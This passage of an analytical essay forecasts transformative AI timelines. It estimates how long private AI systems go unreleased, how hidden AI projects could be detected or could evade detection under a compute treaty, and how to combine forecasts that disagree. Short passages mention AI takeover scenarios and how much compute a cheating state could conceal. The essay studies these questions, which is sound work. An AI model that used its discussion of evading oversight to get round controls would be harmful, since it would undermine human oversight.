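For about a week, the company that knew the most about those agents did not know what they had done. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that somebody at the front of the field can see what is happening. If AI systems do more of the research, even the people who own the computers could miss an important advance for a while.

### How much a six-month lag can hide

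| Case | What the public waited for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 model | ChatGPT, a rival of similar ability | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | Release | 6 months |
| Voice Engine | Announcement | More than a year |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Release | At least a month, and still waiting on 31 October |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Disclosure | Up to 4 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Full accounts | 6 weeks |

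A reasonable estimate of the usual gap between a working system and its release is about six months, though there are too few cases to give a precise figure. News of what a system can do, or of what has gone wrong, has recently taken between a few weeks and four months to get out. Like Grimes's, these estimates can't count secrets that never got out, so they omit any system that nobody outside the laboratories has heard of.

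On current trends, a six-month lead is substantial but limited. If time horizons double every four months, a private system with that lead could do about three weeks' work when the best public system can do one. If private progress were twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic's recent progress, the private system could do eight weeks' work. To get from one week to a full working year in six months, the horizon would have to double about once a month.

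Such a lag therefore can't hide transformative AI unless progress inside the company has become much faster than anything outsiders have measured, as it would in a software-only intelligence explosion. In Eth and Davidson's fastest example, the whole series of doublings takes less than twelve weeks, so it could begin and end between two product releases. Someone who saw only the released systems would see steady progress and then, with little or no warning, the result of the explosion.

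A six-month lag between private and released systems hardly matters to a forecaster who expects transformative AI to take several decades, but it is a quarter of the wait for someone whose median forecast is two years away. A forecaster with that shorter timeline should check whether her evidence comes from released systems or from what companies report about their private ones.

We can also use the lag to roughly estimate the chance that transformative AI has already been built in secret, which Ord said he couldn't quite rule out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance each year that some company will build such a system, and that the company would always keep it secret for six months. She should give about a 4% chance that one already exists. If her yearly chance is 1%, the figure is 0.5%. Both figures are too high if some companies would announce their success at once, or if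 the computers running the system would attract attention sooner.

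## What a hidden project would need and what would give it away

The more of those computers the project needs, the more attention they would attract. With today's methods, building a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a town or even a city, at least a few hundred people with rare skills, and billions of dollars. Outsiders can look for traces of all four, but they can usually learn more from these traces about a project's size than about its purpose.

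### Chips

Chips are the easiest input to trace, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory AI chips need. MIRI's governance team lists these bottlenecks in a post about secret AI projects and adds that China is developing its own supply chain.

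Investigators can compare the number of chips a customer has bought with the number at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in less than three years, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in its data centres. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the other 50,000 among chips that may have reached China despite American export controls, though its calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

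The list comes from indictments and news reports, and covers nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. To estimate the true total, Epoch guessed the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Its central guess was 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It chose 25% partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. If investigators have found 100,000 H100-equivalents that actually reached China, the total is 400,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

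Epoch made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both methods use journalists' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

If 660,000 chips were smuggled, they would have made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. They could have supplied a leading laboratory if a single buyer had held them all. But reporters found more than 70 dealers, many of whom sold only dozens of chips a month, which suggests that the chips went to many buyers.

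Official purchases also leave a trail. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named the Nvidia products the buyers wanted, and some appeared in the military's own procurement channels. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries. That sum would buy roughly 750 H100-equivalents at about $17,700 each, the price implied by the largest smuggling indictment. This is about a thousandth of Epoch's estimate.

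Investigators can therefore find quite small transactions and still miss most of the total. The procurement notices also come from buyers willing to publish them, so they are a poor guide to how often a secret project would appear in such records.

Nobody outside China knows how much computing power the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that estimates vary widely and argues that the American government needs better ways to monitor it. If analysts can't agree on the total, they are unlikely to notice a hidden project using a few percent of it.

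### Power, people and money

Large data centres need substations, power lines and cooling equipment, which show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. A government project could be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers one with 27 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It would draw 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts and the 7.1-gigawatt capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant.

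Those figures work out to 274 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips smuggled to China would draw about 180 megawatts, a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. This assumes that chips will become more efficient. An actual H100 uses up to 700 watts, so older chips would need at least two and a half times as much power, not counting cooling. Power use is therefore a good clue to a project the size of Colossus 2, but a much weaker one to a project with 10,000 chips, which might draw only 3 to 10 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do.

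The people may be harder to replace than the chips. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. If many of these people stopped publishing or left for an unnamed employer, their colleagues would probably notice, just as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Anyone who joined the project could also leak its existence.

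This trace will fade if AI takes over more of the research. The MIRI post assumed that AI systems weren't yet good enough to drive progress, and warned that once they were, secret projects would be harder to detect. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that this is already starting to happen.

Spending is the least specific clue, because an outsider who noticed it might not know what it was for. At the price in the indictment, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion, around a ninth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Few companies could spend that much without their lenders, shareholders or auditors finding out. A large state could more easily hide it in a secret budget.

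### How much computing power could escape a treaty

Two groups have estimated how much computing power a cheating state could hide under an international agreement to restrict AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's full draft treaty, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Governments would use sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers to look for undeclared chips.

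MIRI's post on secret projects gives a personal guess that the search would miss 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, with the caveat that "nobody knows". The number should fall over time as chips break down and inspectors find more of them.

Even 10,000 H100s, the lower figure, could do as much computation in two months as outsiders think GPT-4's training required, if they ran at 40% of full speed. At the same speed, 500,000 could do it in little more than a day. But GPT-4 is now far behind the best systems, and MIRI's guess doesn't cover what someone could build with the hidden chips.

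*AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, China accepts the deal in 2029 and the two countries then check each other's chips. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, and much smaller owners follow. About 1% of the computing power sold in the scenario has no traceable location, but analysts later find half of that in data centres they identify from satellite images.

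A supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could divert if it prepared for a year before the deal and both governments were competent. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post about further research, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the project later.

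The other half of the method is to estimate how much a shortage of chips would slow the project. The group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power for research, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the overall result that a secret project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Its author, Scott Alexander, puts the hidden share at 1.5%, slightly above the top of the interval quoted for that share.

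A simplified version shows where the decade comes from. Suppose that the leading project in an all-out race would take one year to go from automating its programmers to building an AI capable of taking over the world, which is about what the group expects. Suppose also that every tenfold cut in computing power has the same effect. A hidden project would then take this long:

| Its computing power, compared with the leader's | If a tenfold cut means 3.5 times slower | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
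|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| One twentieth | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| One hundredth | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

On the central guess, a hidden project with less than about a twentieth of the leader's computing power needs more than a decade. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be that far behind only if the leader had more than about 30 million. That is plausible in the scenario, whose figures imply a world total of about 280 million in 2029. It was impossible at the end of 2025, when the whole world had about 22 million. At that time, a single organisation with all the smuggled chips would have matched xAI's computing power and would not have been that far behind the leader.

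### Without the treaty

No such agreement exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the one they propose is missing. *AI 2040* gives its proposed agreement a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy requires.

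For the same reason, we can't infer from either estimate how much computing power is hidden now. Today there are no compulsory declarations and no foreign inspectors. Chips smuggled to China already provide about 3% of the world's computing power, twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval, although most of them probably went to ordinary users.

A project outside a treaty may not need to hide its chips. A company or government can buy them legally, put them in a building that everyone knows about and keep quiet about what the chips are used for. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors would check whether chips were training new systems or only running existing ones. At present, nobody outside the owner's organisation routinely checks this.

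Small hidden projects also matter less while there is no treaty. Both plans would stop or slow all the legal projects, giving a cheat many years to catch up. In an open race, a project with a twentieth of the leader's computing power would probably be unfinished when the leader was done. It could reach transformative AI first only if it had a better method or the leaders stopped.

### Why fewer chips might be enough

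Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, and they spread much more easily than chips. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and that a hidden project learns every new technique immediately. With a hundredth of a leading company's computing power, it would take a little over four years to match what that company can do today. That is far sooner than the 36 years in the table, though matching today's best system isn't the same as starting an intelligence explosion.

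The AI Futures Project tried to allow for this. Its plan limits new algorithms and lets legal projects progress mainly by using more chips, an approach a secret project can't copy. A reader asked what would prevent the secret project from rediscovering the banned algorithms. If it could rediscover them, the estimate of a decade would be too long. Outside the scenario, algorithms are improving without such limits.

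AI researchers also make many discoveries with very little hardware. MIRI's team cites a study which found that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A project with 10,000 chips, the low end of MIRI's range, could run more than 600 experiments of that size at once. Controls on chips would therefore not affect most of this research.

But the remaining third may account for more than a third of the progress, and an idea that works in a small test often needs a large one to show that it is useful. The study is still a reason to move towards the lower figure of 3.5 for each tenfold cut in computing power. At that figure, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would take 12 years instead of 36.

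A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects could make the whole calculation irrelevant. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that each of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, which may be enough to match one human brain. If it is, the hidden chips could run 1.5 million brains at human speed, or 15,000 at a hundred times human speed, and a project could succeed with so few chips that none of the methods above would find it. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, the same chips could run only 1.5 to 15 brains at human speed, and a brain-like algorithm wouldn't help a small project unless it were far more efficient than the brain.

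### What silence is worth

So far nobody has published convincing evidence of a hidden project to build transformative AI. As in the earlier example of a quiet year, how reassuring that is depends on how likely outsiders would have been to notice one. Let p be the probability that a project exists, before considering the silence, and d the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the probability after hearing nothing is

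p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 5% and d at 80%, this is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. Other values of d give very different answers:

| Chance that the public would have heard | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The first row uses Epoch's central guess for chip smuggling, which may be too low for a whole project because a project leaves more than one kind of trace. If chips, power, staff and money each had an independent 25% chance of exposing it, the chance of at least one exposure would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

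The chances of exposure are probably not independent, because an organisation that is good at hiding one trace is probably good at hiding the others. Suppose half of all such organisations are careful, with a 5% chance of exposure from each trace, and half are careless, with a 45% chance. The average is still 25%, but the chance of at least one exposure falls to 55%. Finding no traces would then reduce the probability that a hidden project exists from 5% to 2.3%.

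Somebody can also discover a project without telling the public, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If there is an 80% chance that some intelligence agency finds the project but only half of such discoveries become public, d is 40%, and the probability falls only from 5% to 3%.

Exposure can also take time. Epoch notes that a long time passed between the American government's decision to stop certain shipments to a suspected smuggler and the indictment that made the case public. If a project has an 80% chance of exposure over two years, and the risk is constant, the chance of exposure in the first three months is only 18%. A year in which no project is exposed is therefore good evidence against a project that began two years ago, but poor evidence against one that began this summer.

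Silence also changes which kind of hidden project is most likely. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of a large project, which the public would hear about 90% of the time, and a 1% chance of a small team with a new method, which it would hear about 10% of the time. After a period of silence, the chance of a large project falls to 0.4%, but the chance of a small team falls only to 0.9%. The small team's share of the total probability rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds. The silence should therefore be very reassuring to someone who doubts that a small team could succeed, but not to someone who agrees with Byrnes.

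A hidden project can also exist for years without succeeding. If a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that one exists, and a 5% chance that such a project would succeed within the next year, the chance of a surprise from it is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The 5% is even harder to estimate than d. MIRI's post discusses one way to learn more, in which international authorities would run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as a secret one might have, to see how far it got. The post takes no firm position on whether this would be wise, because the test could itself produce the dangerous system.

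d is close to zero for physical traces if a company's data centres are already public knowledge. Colossus 2 looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Satellite images, chip sales and electricity records therefore can't lower the rough estimates of 0.5% and 4% for a finished system that a company is keeping to itself, and only information from inside the company could.

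## Combining forecasts that disagree

Adding a small chance of a secret success to an ordinary forecast takes only simple arithmetic, but choosing the ordinary forecast is harder. Kokotajlo, Erdil and Hanson have all thought carefully about the question, yet their median dates range from about 2030 to about 2150. A forecaster could adopt the date of whoever convinces her most, or she could combine their forecasts, in which case she has to choose a weight for each and a formula for combining them.

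### Ord's case for broad timelines

In a Forethought essay of March 2026, Toby Ord argued that when well-informed people go on disagreeing, everyone should spread their own probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing one side's forecast. Anyone who gives a narrow range must be almost certain that the others are wrong. But when two people are equally good at judging a question, each will have judged it less well than the other about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and Ord doubts that anyone is well placed to assess all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

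Ord also argues that many forecasters already have broad forecasts, including some known for early dates. He reports Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. It peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Ord imagines a smart policymaker replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and he considers that a pretty good summary.

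Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. In July he still thought it was probably about a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

Kokotajlo's curve shows that even someone who agrees with him completely should forecast a wide range of dates. Under the argument from disagreement, that person should also give some weight to people whose curves centre on different dates, but the argument doesn't establish how much. All these figures predate METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, after which Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier.

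### Three views in one forecast

A mixture distribution is a weighted average of several forecasts, in which each weight is the credence a person gives to the reasoning behind that forecast. To see how one behaves, take three views that each have the form

F(t) = t / (t + m)

Laplace's rule produces curves for F(t), the chance of arrival within t years. These curves are all wide. If the median wait is m years, the 80% interval runs from m/9 to 9m years.

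The first view has a median of 4 years, like Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay. The second has a median of 20 years, like Erdil's, and the third has the 71 years that Laplace's rule gives for a search that began in 1956. Suppose a forecaster gives them weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. Her chance of arrival within ten years is then

0.40 × 10/14 + 0.35 × 10/30 + 0.25 × 10/81 ≈ 0.43

| Years from now | 4-year view | 20-year view | 71-year view | Mixture |
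|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 31% |
| 10 | 71% | 33% | 12% | 43% |
| 50 | 93% | 71% | 41% | 72% |
| 100 | 96% | 83% | 58% | 82% |

The mixture's median is about 14 years away, close to Ord's, but its 80% interval is even wider than his, from 1 year to about 213. The 4-year view contributes most of the probability for the next year, and the 71-year view contributes most of it beyond two centuries.

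The 10% figure for the first year is probably too high, because curves of this form start at their highest point, while real forecasts usually peak a few years out. Counting from March 2026, the 4-year curve closely matches Kokotajlo's for 2033 and 2037, but it gives a 42% chance of arrival by January 2029, while he gave 28%. According to Ord, Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival within one year at about 10%. Using that figure in place of 20% lowers the mixture's chance for the first year to 6%.

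Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a hidden project finishes within the year. The one-year figure rises from 10% to about 12%, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 0.12, while the median moves only about nine months earlier. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about hidden projects and still have nearly the same median. But if they are planning for next year, the disagreement affects about a sixth of the total risk.

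The weights should change as time passes. Under the three views, the chance that ten years will pass without transformative AI is 29%, 67% and 88%. If that happens, multiplying each weight by the matching chance and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of about 20%, 41% and 39%. This follows a theorem by Howard Raiffa. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) illustrate it in *Opinion Pooling* with two equally expert racegoers. When they learn that a horse won yesterday, the one who had expected it to win deserves more weight about today's race.

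After those ten years, the forecaster's median would be another 38 years away, in about 2074. If she updated each curve but forgot to change the weights, she would get 28 years. Both figures assume that over the ten years she learns only that transformative AI hasn't arrived. In practice she would also see how far AI had progressed, and that could easily matter more than the fact that it hadn't arrived.

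### Averages, odds and vetoes

Philosophers call this kind of weighted average linear pooling. Epoch AI used it in a review of published timelines, weighting each one by how much Epoch's team trusted it. Epoch warned that the combined dates should be treated with extra caution because the timelines used different definitions of advanced AI. The same is true of the mixture above, since Kokotajlo's forecast was for expert-level cognitive work, Erdil's was for the automation of remote jobs, and the estimate from Laplace's rule was for human-level AI.

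The main alternative, geometric pooling, multiplies instead of adding. One common version uses odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The forecaster raises each view's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and converts the answer back into a probability. For the three curves above, the odds of arrival within t years are simply t/m, so the combined curve has the same form, with a median of

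4^0.40 × 20^0.35 × 71^0.25 ≈ 14.4 years

She could also take the weighted median of the three probabilities at each date. In this example, that is always the 20-year view's probability.

| Method | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10% | 43% | 82% | 14 years | 1 to 213 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 41% | 87% | 14 years | 1.6 to 130 years |
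| Median | 5% | 33% | 83% | 20 years | 2.2 to 180 years |

The first two methods give almost the same median. They differ at the extremes, where the average gives more probability to both next year and the century after next.

The average and the geometric pool also react very differently to an extreme opinion. If the person with the 71-year view lowers her chance for the first year from 1.4% to one in a million, the average falls only from 10% to 9.7%, while the geometric pool falls from 6.5% to 0.6%. If she says zero, the geometric pool becomes zero even if everyone else is almost certain of arrival, so one overconfident person can override the whole group. But if she had seen the internal results of every leading laboratory, her one in a million would be extremely informative, and the average would barely reflect it.

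The right choice depends on what the forecasts represent. If exactly one of the three views is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which, the average follows from the rules of probability. Averaging therefore suits a dispute about whether AI research can accelerate itself, where each side calculates what follows from its own answer. It suits forecasts less well when people have already allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Kokotajlo's long tail presumably includes the possibility that Erdil is right, so averaging their forecasts counts some of that doubt twice.

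Specialists disagree about the theory too. Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be justifiable as a procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. Baccelli and Stewart consider people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things in *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2023). In that setting, geometric pooling can sometimes give the same answer as a Bayesian who treats each person's opinion as evidence. Linear pooling can do this only in trivial cases.

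Elkin and Pettigrew view averaging more favourably. They point out that if a group uses a combined forecast that isn't a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is always another forecast that every member expects to be more accurate. They also point out that when guesses differ, their average has a smaller squared error than the guesses have on average. In their example, three people guess the weight of a 91-kilogram marrow as 100, 94 and 93 kilograms. Their squared errors average about 31, but the squared error of their average guess is about 22.

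All three guesses were too high, however, so their average was still almost five kilograms too high and was less accurate than two of the three. Averaging AI forecasts can likewise cancel out errors in opposite directions, but it can't correct the error when every forecaster has underestimated progress.

A drawback of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that transformative AI will not arrive by 2050. One gives a one in six chance that it arrives before 2035 and a one in three chance that it arrives between then and 2050, and the other swaps those two figures. If the forecaster pools only two periods, before and after 2050, the chance that AI does not arrive by 2050 stays at 50%. Pooling all three periods raises it to 51%, even though both people put it at 50%.

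Some of these methods can't be used on real survey data. When Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he couldn't take the geometric mean of odds, because for nearly every year some respondents' curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1. He found that the median always started below the average and later overtook it.

The difference was very large for the automation of every occupation. Most respondents' curves were close to 100% by 2500, but a minority gave probabilities low enough to keep the average below 80% until 2843. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near 0 and another with probabilities near 1, so an average in the middle described hardly anyone's opinion. He used the median in his own summary, though he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

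The method matters much less when the forecasts contain few extreme probabilities. David Atkinson combined the timelines in Epoch's review with one newer forecast, using the geometric mean of odds, and found the results "pretty similar" to Epoch's. He got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100.

### How much each person should count

Ord's argument is strongest if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. In their standard example, by David Christensen, he works out that each diner at a restaurant owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should become less confident in his answer and consider hers equally likely to be right. He can't dismiss her answer merely because it differs from his, since she could dismiss his for the same reason.

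Elkin and Pettigrew describe several replies. Thomas Kelly argues that the right response to disagreement depends on all the evidence, including how well each person reasoned from it, so it is sometimes reasonable to keep one's own view. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. She would conclude that something was wrong with the colleague and keep her view of arithmetic.

Few disputes about AI are as clear as the diners'. The diners use the same method on the same bill, while Kokotajlo and Hanson use different evidence and different models, so it is hard to say whether they are peers. Someone who thinks she understands the technology much better than the sceptics can reasonably give her own view more weight, but her forecast will still be broad. Suppose she holds the 4-year view and thinks it is ten times as likely to be right as each of the other two. Taking those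 two into account lowers her chance of arrival within ten years from 71% to 63%, and moves the date by which she is 90% sure of arrival from 36 years away to 75.

Weights based on past accuracy could be better. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold, which was less wrong than the superforecasters' 2.3%. If both groups started with equal weights, Raiffa's rule would give the specialists 79% of the weight after this one question. That seems far too much for a forecast of transformative AI, which depends on much more than mathematical ability.

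### Shared evidence

Forecasters read each other's work and use the same measurements, so several forecasts may be little more than one forecast repeated. Suppose five forecasts are averaged with equal weight. Three have 4-year medians and depend mainly on METR's measurements, and the other two have medians of 20 and 71 years. The average gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within nine years. If the three similar forecasts are counted as one, the average takes 18 years to reach 50%.

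Some recent forecasts rely on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates in November after the same METR estimate, so their later agreement tells us much less than it would if each had used separate evidence. Forecasts of a late arrival can overlap too, since both Hanson and users of Laplace's rule rely on AI's long history without success.

Averaging makes the opposite mistake when the evidence is independent. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss another of Christensen's examples, in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague agrees with her. If they had used separate evidence and started with even odds, she should multiply their odds of 97 to 3 and 96 to 4, which gives 776 to 1, or 99.9%. But if they had both read the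 same laboratory report, the colleague's opinion would mostly confirm that she had read it correctly.

A careful forecaster would group forecasts by their evidence before weighting them. She might put forecasts based on METR's time horizons in one group and those based on chip revenue in another. If both groups pointed to an early date for separate reasons, she could be more confident of it than either group alone would justify. A simple average can't reflect that added confidence, because it always falls between the forecasts it combines.

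### When evidence should narrow the range

Ord recommends a broad forecast because there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date, so better evidence should change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster with the three-view mixture thinks METR's November estimate was three times as likely on the 4-year view as on either of the others. Her weights become 67%, 19% and 14%, and her median falls from 14 years to seven and a half. Her 80% interval still runs from about eight months to 121 years.

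Evidence that favours one view can therefore move the middle of a forecast a long way without narrowing its range. Even complete confidence in the 4-year view would leave an interval of about five months to 36 years. A narrower range would require evidence about the remaining steps. For example, if a laboratory had automated all its research and each new system was arriving in half the time of the last, its staff could reasonably give a range of months. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord says that uncertainty on this scale is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us.

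Disagreement alone doesn't justify a particular width for the combined forecast. Two people might name dates a century apart because one has made an arithmetic mistake, and correcting the mistake is better than averaging the dates. Ord's argument applies to disagreements that remain after this kind of checking. The dispute over whether AI research can accelerate itself is a good candidate, since the best estimates of the crucial ratio still fall on both sides of 1.

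### One curve or a set of them

A mixture gives exact probabilities even when its weights are guesses. Some philosophers prefer imprecise probability, which represents an opinion by a set of probabilities. In one version that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, the forecaster keeps each person's curve instead of averaging them. For the three views above, she would put the chance of arrival between 1% and 20% within a year, between 12% and 71% within ten years and between 41% and 93% within fifty. Another version also includes every weighted average of the curves, which gives the same ranges.

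This describes deep uncertainty more accurately than a single 43%, and nobody has to invent weights. It also keeps the disagreement visible. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether everyone gave about 43% or whether half gave close to 0% and half almost 90%.

The drawback of using a set of forecasts is that anyone with an extreme view can widen its range. If one person is 99% sure that transformative AI will arrive within a year, the one-year range becomes 1% to 99%. Giving that person a weight of 1% in the mixture would raise the one-year chance only from 10% to 11%. Elkin and Pettigrew accept that such people deserve little or no weight, but say it is far from certain how best to do this with a set.

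A forecaster who keeps a set of views can also be slow to learn from evidence. After ten years without transformative AI, the forecaster would update each curve, and the chance of arrival in the following ten years would be 42%, 25% or 11%, depending on the view. But the 4-year view would stay in the set on the same terms as the others, even though its prediction had been the worst. In the mixture, its weight would have fallen by half.

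The forecaster can compromise by keeping the mixture and varying the weights within limits that seem reasonable. Suppose she can't decide whether to give the 4-year view a weight of 20% or 60%, and divides the rest between the other two in the same proportions as before. Her chance of arrival is then 7% to 13% within a year, 34% to 53% within ten years and 66% to 79% within fifty. These ranges are much narrower than those of the full set, and they show how much her forecast depends on a weight that she can't justify precisely.

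## Deciding when the date cannot be pinned down

A forecaster who can only put the chance of transformative AI within ten years between 34% and 53% still has to decide what to do now. Ord's Forethought essay describes two mistakes he thinks policymakers often make in this position.

One mistake is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A minister who hears that experts can't rule out 2045 may plan as though they had predicted it. Ord compares this to a mayor carrying on as before after learning that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, because the experts also think it may not erupt. The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord argues that by the time they do, only the bluntest and least effective responses will still be possible.

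Avoiding both mistakes means preparing for several dates at once. But money and people are limited, and even those who accept a broad forecast disagree about which dates deserve most of the effort.

### Early dates or slow projects

A person can focus on preparing for early dates without thinking them likely. The expected benefit of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by what people in this debate call leverage, the difference the work would make if the scenario happened.

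One LessWrong reader, replying to the Forethought essay, thought most people should focus on early arrival because their work would have more leverage in that case. Few people work on the problem now, so each contribution counts for more. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, since the companies, technology and officials involved will be much like today's. And if AI arrives before anyone is ready, the danger is greater, so good work can prevent more harm. The reader gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and expected work aimed at early dates to stay useful if AI came later.

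Another reader doubted that last point, arguing that Anthropic and similar companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify working at the frontier, and have pushed it forward as a result. If AI would otherwise have taken decades, that does lasting harm. This is a serious objection to work that speeds AI up, but it has little force against better security at laboratories or emergency planning.

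Ord accepts much of the case for early dates, and he told Wiblin (2026) that governments still give them too little weight. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. They may therefore undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone.

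Toby Ord's main example is writing a book. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, about risks to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Since he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if he ignored that risk. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, it would keep 40%.

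This calculation doesn't show that the book is the best use of his time. Suppose a quicker project would be worth 1 unit if AI arrives after five years, and 3 units if it arrives sooner, because so few other people will have had time to help. On Ord's probabilities, the project is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units. To match that, the book would have to be worth 1.75 units if it came out in time. Ord acknowledges that this extra value of early work sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for timelines.

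Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to quantify the difference between worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one, which depends on avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing control of the world. Two contributors scored how good that future would be, on a scale where 1 is certainty of a near-best future. They gave the 2027 world 0.21 and 0.044, and the 2035 world 0.27 and 0.068. Their scores differed by a factor of four or more, but both thought preventing a takeover would be worth more in the 2035 world, by 29% and 54%.

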